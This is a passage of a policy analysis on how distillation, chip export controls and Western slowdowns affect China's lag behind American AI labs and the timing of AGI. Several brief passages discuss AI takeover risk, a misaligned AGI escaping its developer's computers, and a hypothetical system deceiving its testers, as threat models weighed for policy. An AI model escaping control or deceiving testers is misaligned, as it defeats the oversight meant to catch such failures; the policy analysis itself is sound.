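According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months of an expected 13-month American lead. By the Institute's calculation, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. That advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. The Institute used experiments such as DeepSeek's, in which smaller models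 learned from R1, to estimate how much of that lead distillation removes.

80,000 Hours describes the same result as equal to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two statements agree if each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds 3.25 months, and 6.5 months corresponds to two doublings, or a factor of four.

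ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind with drafting and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that a lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

The conclusion depends on how much time a compute advantage is worth. On the Institute's figures, a tenfold advantage is worth about 11 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at one to two years. The table applies both conversions and adds a case with the tenfold compute gap that Ho uses. It then subtracts China's average lag of seven months from the lag implied by the compute gap, to show how much help China would need to be only that far behind.

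| Compute gap | What a tenfold gap is worth | Lag expected from compute | Help needed to reach a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 11 months | 13 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 16-fold | 24 months | 29 months | 22 months |

The last column covers anything that offsets the shortage of chips, including Chinese developers' own ingenuity, so it doesn't show how much of the offset comes from distillation. If the true lag is nine months, because American companies hold models back, every entry in that column falls by two months.

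There is little direct evidence on distillation. In the same kind of R1 experiments, Ho found that distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on a set of difficult science questions, but by multiple orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. He also considered Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed similar models while training on a sixth as much text, partly because of distillation. His weak guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. This is consistent with the Institute's factor of four, but the two estimates draw on some of the same experiments, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to.

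A 16-fold gap in chips puts China 13 months behind only if both sides have equally good training methods. China has them partly because it learns from American work. If it could learn nothing from the United States, it would probably fall further behind. ChinaTalk suspects for the same reason that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, although its headline figure doesn't include the extra time.

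The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady lag is evidence of copying, because Chinese developers would not keep arriving a few months late if they were innovating independently. But Ho thinks the compute gap has also stayed roughly constant, which would keep the capability gap constant even if nobody copied anything.

### The case that distillation matters less

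Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to what Chinese laboratories can do, or that anyone can easily express its effect in months. His main reason is that in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts at a task, which another company's outputs can't replace. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, so Chinese laboratories need their own chips and training systems for this stage. Their published research shows that the systems are excellent.

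Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese laboratories much. He thinks distilled examples mainly give a model a good starting point, and the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's original R1 paper showed that a model could begin reinforcement learning without such examples, although the result was less efficient and somewhat odd. He adds that American companies also learn from others by paying human experts to write out solutions, and that Chinese companies could hire experts at home.

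Both arguments are about distillation, so they don't address the rest of drafting. Millidge also says that laboratories, including his own, prefer distillation because it is vastly cheaper than paying people. That supports a smaller estimate of the gain, but losing distillation would still hurt a company short of money and chips. Anthropic's account of DeepSeek also makes the distinction between distillation and reinforcement learning less sharp. Some of the February requests were for Claude to grade answers, and a developer can use grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks it very unlikely that DeepSeek was using the grades in a live training run.

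Lambert was responding to the February disclosure, before the far larger campaigns became public. Those campaigns don't refute his argument about reinforcement learning, but they show that several Chinese companies thought the data was worth a lot of effort.

Chinese laboratories have made advances of their own. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which makes models more efficient, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Kyle Chan said that distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress, and that American researchers recognised the innovations as genuine. Ho still sees no reason to expect laboratories with less compute to innovate faster. Testing new ideas takes compute, American companies pay researchers more, and many of the largest advances, such as reasoning models, came from OpenAI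 and Google.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may provide better evidence than these arguments. AI Under Heaven reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason was to avoid trouble with the White House. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang also thought that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard for the company to pull ahead. If ByteDance keeps pace with its Chinese rivals while obeying the ban, the estimate of 6.5 months will look too high. The test would be imperfect because ByteDance would still benefit from its rivals' published methods.

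### The attempt to cut off distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning that their models produce before an answer, because that reasoning is especially useful for training other models. They also use automated classifiers to detect attempts at extraction. Anthropic has begun to charge for some requests that Claude refuses, so failed attempts can cost money. According to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), the two companies and Google have also set up a way to coordinate, the White House has issued a memorandum against such extraction, and both houses of Congress are working on legislation.

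Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers previously recovered hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 percent. Both claims are self-reported, but Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue because of its measures, which at least suggests that they are more than symbolic.

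Cutting the data available for distillation by 90 percent could reduce the benefit by less than 90 percent. Epoch AI reports that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A 90 percent cut would leave 10 billion, still more than enough for a project like R1's, while a 99 percent cut would leave 1 billion, which is too few. Copying today's more capable models may take more data, but the difference between a 90 and a 99 percent cut could easily determine whether distillation remains worthwhile.

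Even Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. ChinaTalk notes that a grey market of resellers already exists, and that hiding a model's reasoning offers less protection in coding, where developers can see the finished code and check it by running it. Chinese models are also closest to the frontier in coding, the skill that recursive self-improvement relies on most. Lambert thinks fully blocking distillation is almost impossible while companies sell access to their models, and that restricting chip sales would achieve far more.

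Anthropic has claimed that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would profit from both policies. A 12-month lead is close to the Institute's 13 months, but a 24-month lead would require China to lose access to chips as well as distillation, or to have benefited more from copying than the Institute thinks.

Nobody can yet say how much of any change in the lag came from the measures against distillation. Tom's Hardware reported that the lag might grow to nine months, from between three and six, but named no source for the nine-month figure. It also reported that DeepSeek was struggling with the new obstacles. But at about the same time, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and strong new American models had just come out. Artificial Analysis had also changed its index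 in a way that slightly lowered Chinese scores.

### What happens to the follower when the leader slows

A follower could stay seven months behind because it gets nearly all its progress from the leader, in which case it would stall soon after the leader stopped. It could also be able to advance just as fast alone, and trail only because it has fewer chips. A chart of capabilities would look the same in both cases as long as the leader keeps advancing.

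A rough calculation from the Institute's figures covers a case in between, in which American development stops today and Chinese compute and methods keep improving at their present rate. With the help of released American models, Chinese developers would reach today's frontier in about 6.5 months, but they would then have nothing stronger to imitate. With only their own resources, they would have needed about 13 months to reach that level. They would therefore start to move clearly beyond it after roughly 13 months, so the American lead would last about twice as long as the lag suggests.

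Chinese developers might pass it in less than 13 months. A laboratory can improve a distilled model through reinforcement learning, and Lambert points out that such a model sometimes beats the one it learned from. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he believes this was largely because Sonnet had learned from internal versions of Opus. Chinese developers might also take much longer than 13 months if their methods improved more slowly without new American ones to copy.

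Losing distillation alone delays a follower by some months, which lowers c' noticeably only over a short horizon. If the follower also loses a steady supply of new methods, that slows its progress in every later year, so this second loss matters more over long horizons. Researchers have not estimated it in months.

Slowing the leader without stopping it should also slow followers, if they depend on it at all. In *America First*, mtslive considers it very plausible that slowing American AI would slow open models from the rest of the world, given how much Kimi K3 seems to have borrowed from American developers. ChinaTalk reaches a similar view, but neither source shows that followers would slow as much as the leader.

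Followers can also become less dependent on the leaders. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that China would always be a follower if it did not close the gap between originality and imitation. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies that now distil because it is quick would have a stronger reason to build up their own research, as ByteDance has done. An estimate of their dependence in 2026 may therefore overstate how much a restriction would hold them back several years later.

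## How fast a follower could advance alone

If Western development stopped and China carried on, China would need electricity, researchers, money, chips and better algorithms. It already has plenty of some of these.

Anthropic counts abundant, cheap energy among China's strengths. *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a data-centre campus in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and more and more of them stay there to work.

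Chinese AI companies have less money than American ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that five American companies planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it on AI. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs figures of $764 billion for the United States and $102 billion for China. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise funds. A government that wanted AGI badly enough could fund these companies, but it would have more trouble getting them chips.

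### Where China's computing power comes from

Analysts measure a country's chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. The Institute for Progress expects China's total to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian site ServerNews. American-designed chips would account for about two-thirds of the 8.8 million.

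Many of those chips are outside China. On the Institute's figures, China gets nearly a quarter of its supply through remote access, or renting chips in foreign data centres, and a further fifth from smuggled chips, Hindustan Times reports. The Institute expected the rented share to reach a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data to the rented servers over the internet could have taken months.

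Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute at the time, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Estimates of China's total compute are also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

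The rest comes from legal imports and Chinese factories. The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, but the Chinese government told its companies to hold off on buying it, to protect domestic chipmakers. Chinese firms instead bought more than a million gaming graphics cards that fall just under the export limits.

### The export rules of autumn 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have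 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips, so a limit of 750 chips is low. A Chinese company could still rent small blocks from several unconnected data centres, but these would be better for answering customers' questions than for training one large model. It could also conceal its identity by renting through a middleman. The rule covers such indirect access, but it can be enforced only if someone detects the arrangement.

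Two weeks later Nvidia announced that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run software that verifies where its chips are. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* notes that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. The software runs on just over 100,000 chips so far, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million in 2026.

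The rental rule seems to have had some effect already. Tencent's president said its model training would slow down, and Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu AI has postponed releases and that data centres in the region have spare capacity. The largest Chinese companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips to soften the effect.

If China lost all its rented chips and kept everything else, the 16-fold American advantage in compute would grow to about 21-fold. Without the smuggled chips as well it would be about 29-fold, but those are already in China, so better enforcement can only stop new ones. (Both figures assume that the leading laboratories lose chips in proportion to the country.)

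These controls might not last as long as a ban on AGI would need them. The November rule rescinded an earlier export rule from the Biden administration. A bill to write controls on remote access into law has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. Nvidia already wants to sell more to China, and a Western ban would also take away some of its biggest customers.

### What Chinese factories can make

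Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its newest chip has about half the arithmetic performance of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that keep the processor supplied with data. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese-made stacks. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest depend on a foreign stockpile that should run out this year. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, when that would be about a million H100-equivalents.

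CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, has started producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the stacks work. *Escape Velocity*, by the industry consultancy Futurum, more optimistically puts China one generation behind. That estimate indicates little about how much working memory China can make if most of the stacks are faulty.

Processors may be less of a problem. SMIC, the foundry that makes them for Huawei, lacks the most advanced machines. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips work, compared with 90 percent at Taiwan's TSMC. But SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that SMIC could make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei needed at most 20,000 to make millions of processor dies a month.

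Software is another obstacle. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent its own engineers to help. They still couldn't finish a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Several other estimates of Huawei's output come from organisations with a position on export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations puts it at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, in an article arguing that the controls should stay. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, gives the same percentages, so the two probably share a source. The Institute for Progress, which has argued against selling China better chips, estimates that Chinese production will be 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026. The Hudson Institute repeats that estimate in a paper on American dominance, so it adds no independent support. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since its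 chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell to China, which he says is "nanoseconds behind".

The estimates all put Huawei's output at no more than a few percent of Nvidia's. But that comparison matters most in a race. If the West has stopped, a follower needs enough chips to reach a fixed target, however many Nvidia makes. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory. That would still be far less than Nvidia's output, but about three to four times all the compute China has now.

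National totals can also mislead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the compute one laboratory can concentrate is what matters. China's chips are spread across dozens of developers, and many of the chips are in use serving customers. A state project that requisitioned a tenth of China's chips would have about 460,000 H100-equivalents, but they would be of different makes and in different places.

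### Doing more with the same chips

A follower can also wait for the target to get cheaper. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training data and training methods, so the same capability takes less compute each year. This is called algorithmic efficiency. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, a follower that has 1/G of what it needs today will have enough after

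t = ln G / ln r years

If a target needs 16 times the follower's compute, a threefold gain each year would cut that to 5.3 times after one year and 1.8 times after two, and the follower could reach the target after about two and a half years. The follower would need about a year and a half with a sixfold annual gain, one year with a sixteenfold gain, and about eight months with a sixtyfold gain.

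The threefold rate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). The paper estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly five to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. It measured how well models built up to 2023, before reasoning models existed, predicted text.

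The sixtyfold rate comes from Aaron Scher's LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The post estimates how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has reached it, which is close to the rate that matters for a follower. But developers who arrive later have often distilled stronger models, and a follower with no leader couldn't do that. The sixfold and sixteenfold rates are intermediate cases, not separate estimates.

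The Institute for Progress's estimate of 13 months for a 16-fold gap looks optimistic for a follower with nobody ahead of it. The estimate implies that chips and methods together improve about 13-fold a year at the frontier. China's compute roughly doubles each year, so covering the gap alone in 13 months would require its methods to improve nearly sevenfold a year, more than the top of Ho and colleagues' interval.

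The size of the gap matters less than the rate, because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap. Anthropic cites a study in which the United States ends up with 11 times China's compute. The Institute for Progress calculated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. At a rate of threefold a year, an 11-fold gap takes 2.2 years to close and a 31-fold gap takes 3.1 years.

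### Problems with the arithmetic

The rates apply to a world in which Western laboratories do much of the research. If those laboratories stop, progress in methods should slow for everyone. A follower short of chips would struggle to make up the loss, because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, according to both Anthropic and Ho.

However, a shortage of chips is a strong reason to work on efficiency. Chan told Congress that Chinese companies and policymakers focus on efficiency more than American ones do, partly because they lack compute. How fast a follower would advance alone is unknown, so the table uses half speed as an example, where a year's progress takes two years.

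The follower's own compute also grows. The Institute forecasts a 1.9-fold increase in 2027. A report by the research firm IDC and Inspur, a Chinese company that makes and sells servers, gives about the same growth for 2026 but an average of only 1.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2030. The last column combines half-speed research with 1.9-fold growth in compute.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time to close a 16-fold gap | At half speed | At half speed, with compute growing 1.9-fold a year |
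|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |
| 16-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 60-fold | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |

At threefold a year, losing half the research speed and gaining more chips almost cancel out. But China's growth in compute depends heavily on foreign chips. If China lost its rented chips and could add only a million H100-equivalents a year from its own factories, the 2.3 years in the top row would become about four. So the export controls could matter about as much as the ban.

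A more serious problem is that nobody knows how much compute AGI requires. The 16-fold target is roughly what the best American laboratories could build now, and those systems aren't AGI. Under the top row's assumptions in the last column, each further tenfold increase in compute adds about 1.9 years. If AGI needs a thousand times more compute than today's frontier, the follower would need about eight years in total. AGI may also require an idea that nobody has had yet, in which case more chips wouldn't be enough.

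AI systems that do AI research could shorten all these times. If they doubled the speed of efficiency research, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the basic 16-fold gap would close in 15 months instead of 30. CNAS warns that this threshold is approaching, and notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. Such assistance is still far short of doubling the speed of research. The chip shortage would also slow automated research, because a follower needs chips to run its AI researchers and their experiments. The speed-up matters most for a follower that is already close, since its models must be good enough to do useful research.

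### Why it matters when the West stops

After a Western ban, followers would keep the papers and open weights already published, the models they had already distilled and the chips they had already bought. The ban could only prevent new additions, so the later it came, the more followers would have.

For a rough comparison, suppose that AGI requires 100 times the effective compute (chips multiplied by efficiency) of today's best American models. If its effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the West would reach AGI in 1.8 years. China starts 16-fold further back, so it needs a 1,600-fold increase. If the West stops now and China advances alone at the pace in the top row's last column, China would reach AGI in 6.2 years.

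If the West continues and stops just before it reaches AGI, China keeps following at the same distance for 1.8 years, then closes the remaining 16-fold gap alone in another 2.3 years. AGI arrives 4.1 years from now, about two years sooner than if the West stops early.

| When the West stops | When AGI arrives | Delay compared with no restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.8 years from now | None |
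| Just before AGI | 4.1 years from now | 2.3 years |
| Now | 6.2 years from now | 4.4 years |

The early stop works better because China advances at the West's pace while the West continues, and much more slowly after it stops. In this example, each year that the West continues saves China slightly more than two years of working alone. The early stop's advantage would be smaller if the new export controls made China fall further behind in the meantime, or if Chinese researchers were nearly as productive without a leader to follow.

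The late stop could easily go worse than the table suggests. SemiAnalysis found that the time open models took to match the leader halved with each new generation of methods. If that continued, a follower could be only a few months behind a near-AGI system. It might also have models strong enough to speed up its own research, or have stolen the leader's weights. After an early stop, the follower would lack those advantages.

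These effects change c', the probability that a follower builds AGI first under the restriction, mainly when the date of AGI falls near the horizon. With a five-year horizon, China reaches AGI in time if the West stops late but not if it stops now. With a ten-year horizon, China reaches AGI in time in both cases, and stopping now would lower c' only if AGI were much harder than in the example or China progressed much more slowly alone.

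## What different restrictions do to the Western lead

The two stops in that example are complete bans, but most proposals would leave Western laboratories running. These proposals differ in how much they would slow the laboratories and how much they would withhold from followers, and the Western lead depends on both.

### Ordinary safety rules

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2025 what American safety legislation would cost. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill all require the largest companies to disclose a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits that already run similar tests spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year, so Alexander assumed a company would spend $25 million, a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People in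 AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested using 1 percent of training costs instead. He added another 1 percent for likely later demands, such as outside audits. With 2 percent of its training budget spent this way, an American company that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times bigger.

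At Alexander's rate of one to two years for a tenfold compute advantage, a rule that makes training 2 percent more expensive shortens the lead by three to six days. The loss is the same if the advantage is 16-fold, because only the proportional change matters. But he also considers the case where he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. One rule that added 10 percent would shorten the lead by two to four weeks. Ten of them would compound to make training 2.6 times as expensive and shorten the lead by five to ten months, which is most or all of the present lead. The arithmetic therefore supports the laws whose costs he estimated, but is little guide to heavier ones.

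It is weakest for rules that cause delay, because extra chips can't always make up the lost time. A rule that made a laboratory wait 30 days before a training run could shorten the lead by up to 30 days, at least five times as much as the 2 percent would. Amodei's proposed law would go further by letting regulators block the run altogether.

Astral Codex Ten also argues that nobody can know yet whether safety rules would shorten the lead at all. Some rules might help protect it, since SB 53 makes companies report how they guard unreleased models against theft, and location tags on chips would make smuggling easier to catch. But reporting security measures doesn't by itself keep spies out. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a better reason to doubt that safety rules would shorten the lead. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already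 delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace that avoided such failures might slow the country little or not at all. The same could be true of safety rules that prevented these failures.

Followers lose little from these rules, since new models still come out at nearly the same time. A few domestic rules would hurt followers more than the West. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* gives the examples of restrictions on publishing AI research and sharing model weights.

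### Delayed release

A rule that delays only a model's public release leaves internal development running, because researchers can use the model for code and experiments on its successor as soon as training ends. The delay might speed up development at first, since chips that would have served customers are free for research. ChinaTalk expects American laboratories to take a financial hit, which might later leave them with less to spend.

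ChinaTalk supposes that learning from American models saves Chinese laboratories about six months, and that American laboratories delay each release by an extra six months. Chinese laboratories then lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve the true gap between American and Chinese laboratories, and might widen it.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March. At the usual seven-month lag, a Chinese company matches it in October, nine months after it was finished. Suppose the American company instead holds the model until September. If the Chinese company depends entirely on released models, it catches up the following April, 15 months after the model was finished. If it gains nothing from released models, it still catches up in October, and the true gap is still nine months. But China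 would appear to be only one month behind on public leaderboards, which could alarm politicians needlessly.

A delay much longer than six months would add little. If ChinaTalk's estimate of the benefit of drafting is right, a Chinese company would also get there by about April without any American help.

Governments have already interfered with releases. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 went offline three days after its launch because the US Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to it, according to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026). Chinese companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules on generative AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that this period "genuinely slowed things down", but he doesn't separate the effect on releases from the effect on research.

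Delayed release does little to reduce the risk from a misaligned AGI, which could escape from its developer's computers before any customer used it. In the earlier example, followers build the first AGI in 15 futures out of 100. If delayed release cut that to 10, the West would probably be first in most of the other five, and the total risk would hardly change. The risk would fall only if developers used the delay to find and fix problems and also held the model back from internal use.

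### Limits on compute and automated research

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, the West paces AI development by limiting compute or automated research. ChinaTalk expects the West to lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute. Each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months on the Institute for Progress's figures, so a laboratory that gave up half of its research compute would fall back by about three months, and one that gave up three-quarters would fall back by six and a half.

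A single American company may have a smaller lead than the country as a whole. Parrack puts the American advantage at 9 to 1 between the two countries but only about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. At the Institute's rate, a 3.5-fold advantage gives a lead of about six months, compared with 13 months for a 16-fold advantage.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out a detailed plan for such limits. The group, which forecasts AI development, wrote it after more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had signed the open letter on pacing. The plan would start with the limits that are easiest to enforce. A rule requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers would amount to a temporary pause, because they couldn't train anything new.

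A longer-lasting version would reserve 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access would check these shares. Companies would have to publish the safety work, including most of the code, so they would gain no private advantage by passing off capability research as safety research. Alternatively, companies could use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In the group's preferred system, which would take the most preparation, outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company was creating, and the government would keep that risk below a limit such as 1 percent a month.

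Some of these rules would help followers. Chinese companies could also read the published safety research, and the group assumes that this research would advance capabilities as much as 5 percent more compute would.

The nine-month rule could be worse for the lead. An American company could release a new model immediately but couldn't use it for its own AI research until nine months after training. A Chinese company that matched the model seven months after its release could use its version for research up to two months before the American company could. The American company would still have more chips, but it would have lost its head start in automated research. In Gan's model, a similar rule raised the global risk when the follower kept racing. The waiting period in Amodei's outline is much shorter than the lead.

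The AI Futures Project argues that pacing AI development in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to distil and steal. It puts the raw lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group doesn't derive the one-year estimate, which is close to the 13 months calculated earlier from the Institute's figures.

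Poor security strengthens the case for pacing. American companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so if a company raced to build a superhuman system, China might steal a copy almost immediately. The group thinks that pacing while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead at the superhuman level than racing would.

### Spending the lead

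Under these proposals, American developers would use their lead to slow down and work on safety, then speed up again if China gets close.

The AI Futures Project illustrates the possible gain with invented numbers. In its example, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. Limits on risk might lower that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead. The group says this would allow each of three companies a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. But at that rate their combined risk would reach 40 percent in about 17 months, before even the 18-month full-speed run ended. If they took an extra year, each would have to stay below about 0.6 percent a month, because the risk would accumulate for longer.

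In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei argues that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. He hopes that pacing can provide an extra year or two, but a seven-month lead would be too short for even one.

His limit would be correct if China's speed didn't depend on American progress. To see what happens if it does, let G be the lead, in months of progress at today's pace. Let s be the leader's speed as a fraction of its present speed. Let a be the follower's speed if the leader stopped, as a fraction of the follower's present speed. Suppose that the two now advance equally fast, and that the follower's speed rises in a straight line with the leader's:

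follower's speed = a + (1 − a)·s

The lead then shrinks by a·(1 − s) each month, while the leader falls behind its original schedule by 1 − s. Each month of delay therefore costs a months of lead, and the follower draws level once the leader has delayed by

G / a months

It makes no difference whether the leader stops briefly or slows down for longer. The table shows the results for a seven-month lead.

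| Follower's speed if the leader stops | Time to draw level if the leader stops | Time to draw level if the leader runs at half speed | Total delay by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of today's | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 9 months | 19 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| 25% | 28 months | 56 months | 28 months |

The top row shows Amodei's limit. The AI Futures Project's estimates imply that *a* is between a third and two-thirds, so the United States could delay by about a year.

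The straight line is a guess. A follower might slow down only after copying the existing models, as in the earlier calculation, so the lead could shrink to almost nothing in about seven months. Followers might also come to depend less on the leader during a long slowdown, which would raise a.

If the West slowed down for longer than this limit, it would lose its lead to China, but AGI could still arrive later than without the restriction, because the new leader would have nobody to copy. Whether that is acceptable depends on how careful the Chinese developer would be and on how much one fears, as Amodei does, an AGI that stays under China's control.

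### A full ban

Under a full ban, s is zero and nobody plans to speed up again. If followers kept at least half their speed, the seven-month lead would be gone within 14 months. The ban in the Sanders–Casar bill would be permanent, so American companies could not legally build a superintelligence in response to a Chinese one unless Congress repealed the law.

A ban also withholds more from followers than the other restrictions do. But if companies kept selling access to their current models, as they would under the AI Futures Project's version of a pause, Chinese developers could continue to distill them.

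The best time to act differs between a ban and pacing. An early ban delays AGI for longer than a late one, as in the earlier example. But a government that wants to reach AGI first has a reason to delay pacing. It can use each month of its lead only once, and the AI Futures Project expects a month to be more useful later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research. The project's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would be good today, but they agree on starting once AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They also warn that a government that plans to wait may change its mind or recognise the milestone too late.

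The next table puts the four designs in the terms of the basic formula.

| Restriction | West builds the first AGI (w) | A Western AGI is misaligned (m_W) | Follower builds the first AGI (c) | Western lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety rules | Hardly changes | Less likely if the rules work | Hardly changes | Days or weeks shorter |
| Delayed release | Hardly changes | Less likely if developers use the time well | Slightly less likely | The same or longer |
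| Limits on compute or automated research | Somewhat less likely | Less likely if developers use the time well | Somewhat more likely | Months shorter |
| Full ban | Almost impossible | No longer matters | Much more likely | Gone in about a year |

### The case against slowing down alone

Some people who want an international agreement still oppose a slowdown by the United States alone, just as someone can support nuclear arms treaties without wanting one side to disarm first. They argue that a lead is most valuable when AGI is nearly finished. Suppose a laboratory at that stage discovers that its system has been deceiving testers, and finding out why will take several months. If the nearest rival is a year behind, the government can order the laboratory to stop. If the rival is a month behind, stopping means losing the lead, so the government would have to be far more certain of the danger.

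On this view, an early slowdown wastes the months of lead that would matter most. It may also slow followers, but mainly while their progress is less dangerous, and the gap still narrows. If the hoped-for treaty then failed, the race to AGI would be tighter than if the United States had never slowed down.

The timeline supports part of this argument, because the lead shrinks whenever a is above zero. If a is 0.5, a year at half speed delays the American frontier by six months and cuts a seven-month lead to about four. The United States gains six extra months for research now but loses three months during which it could have stopped later. That could be a good trade if researchers can already learn a lot from today's models about controlling stronger ones, as Amodei believes, but a bad one if the crucial problems appear only near AGI.

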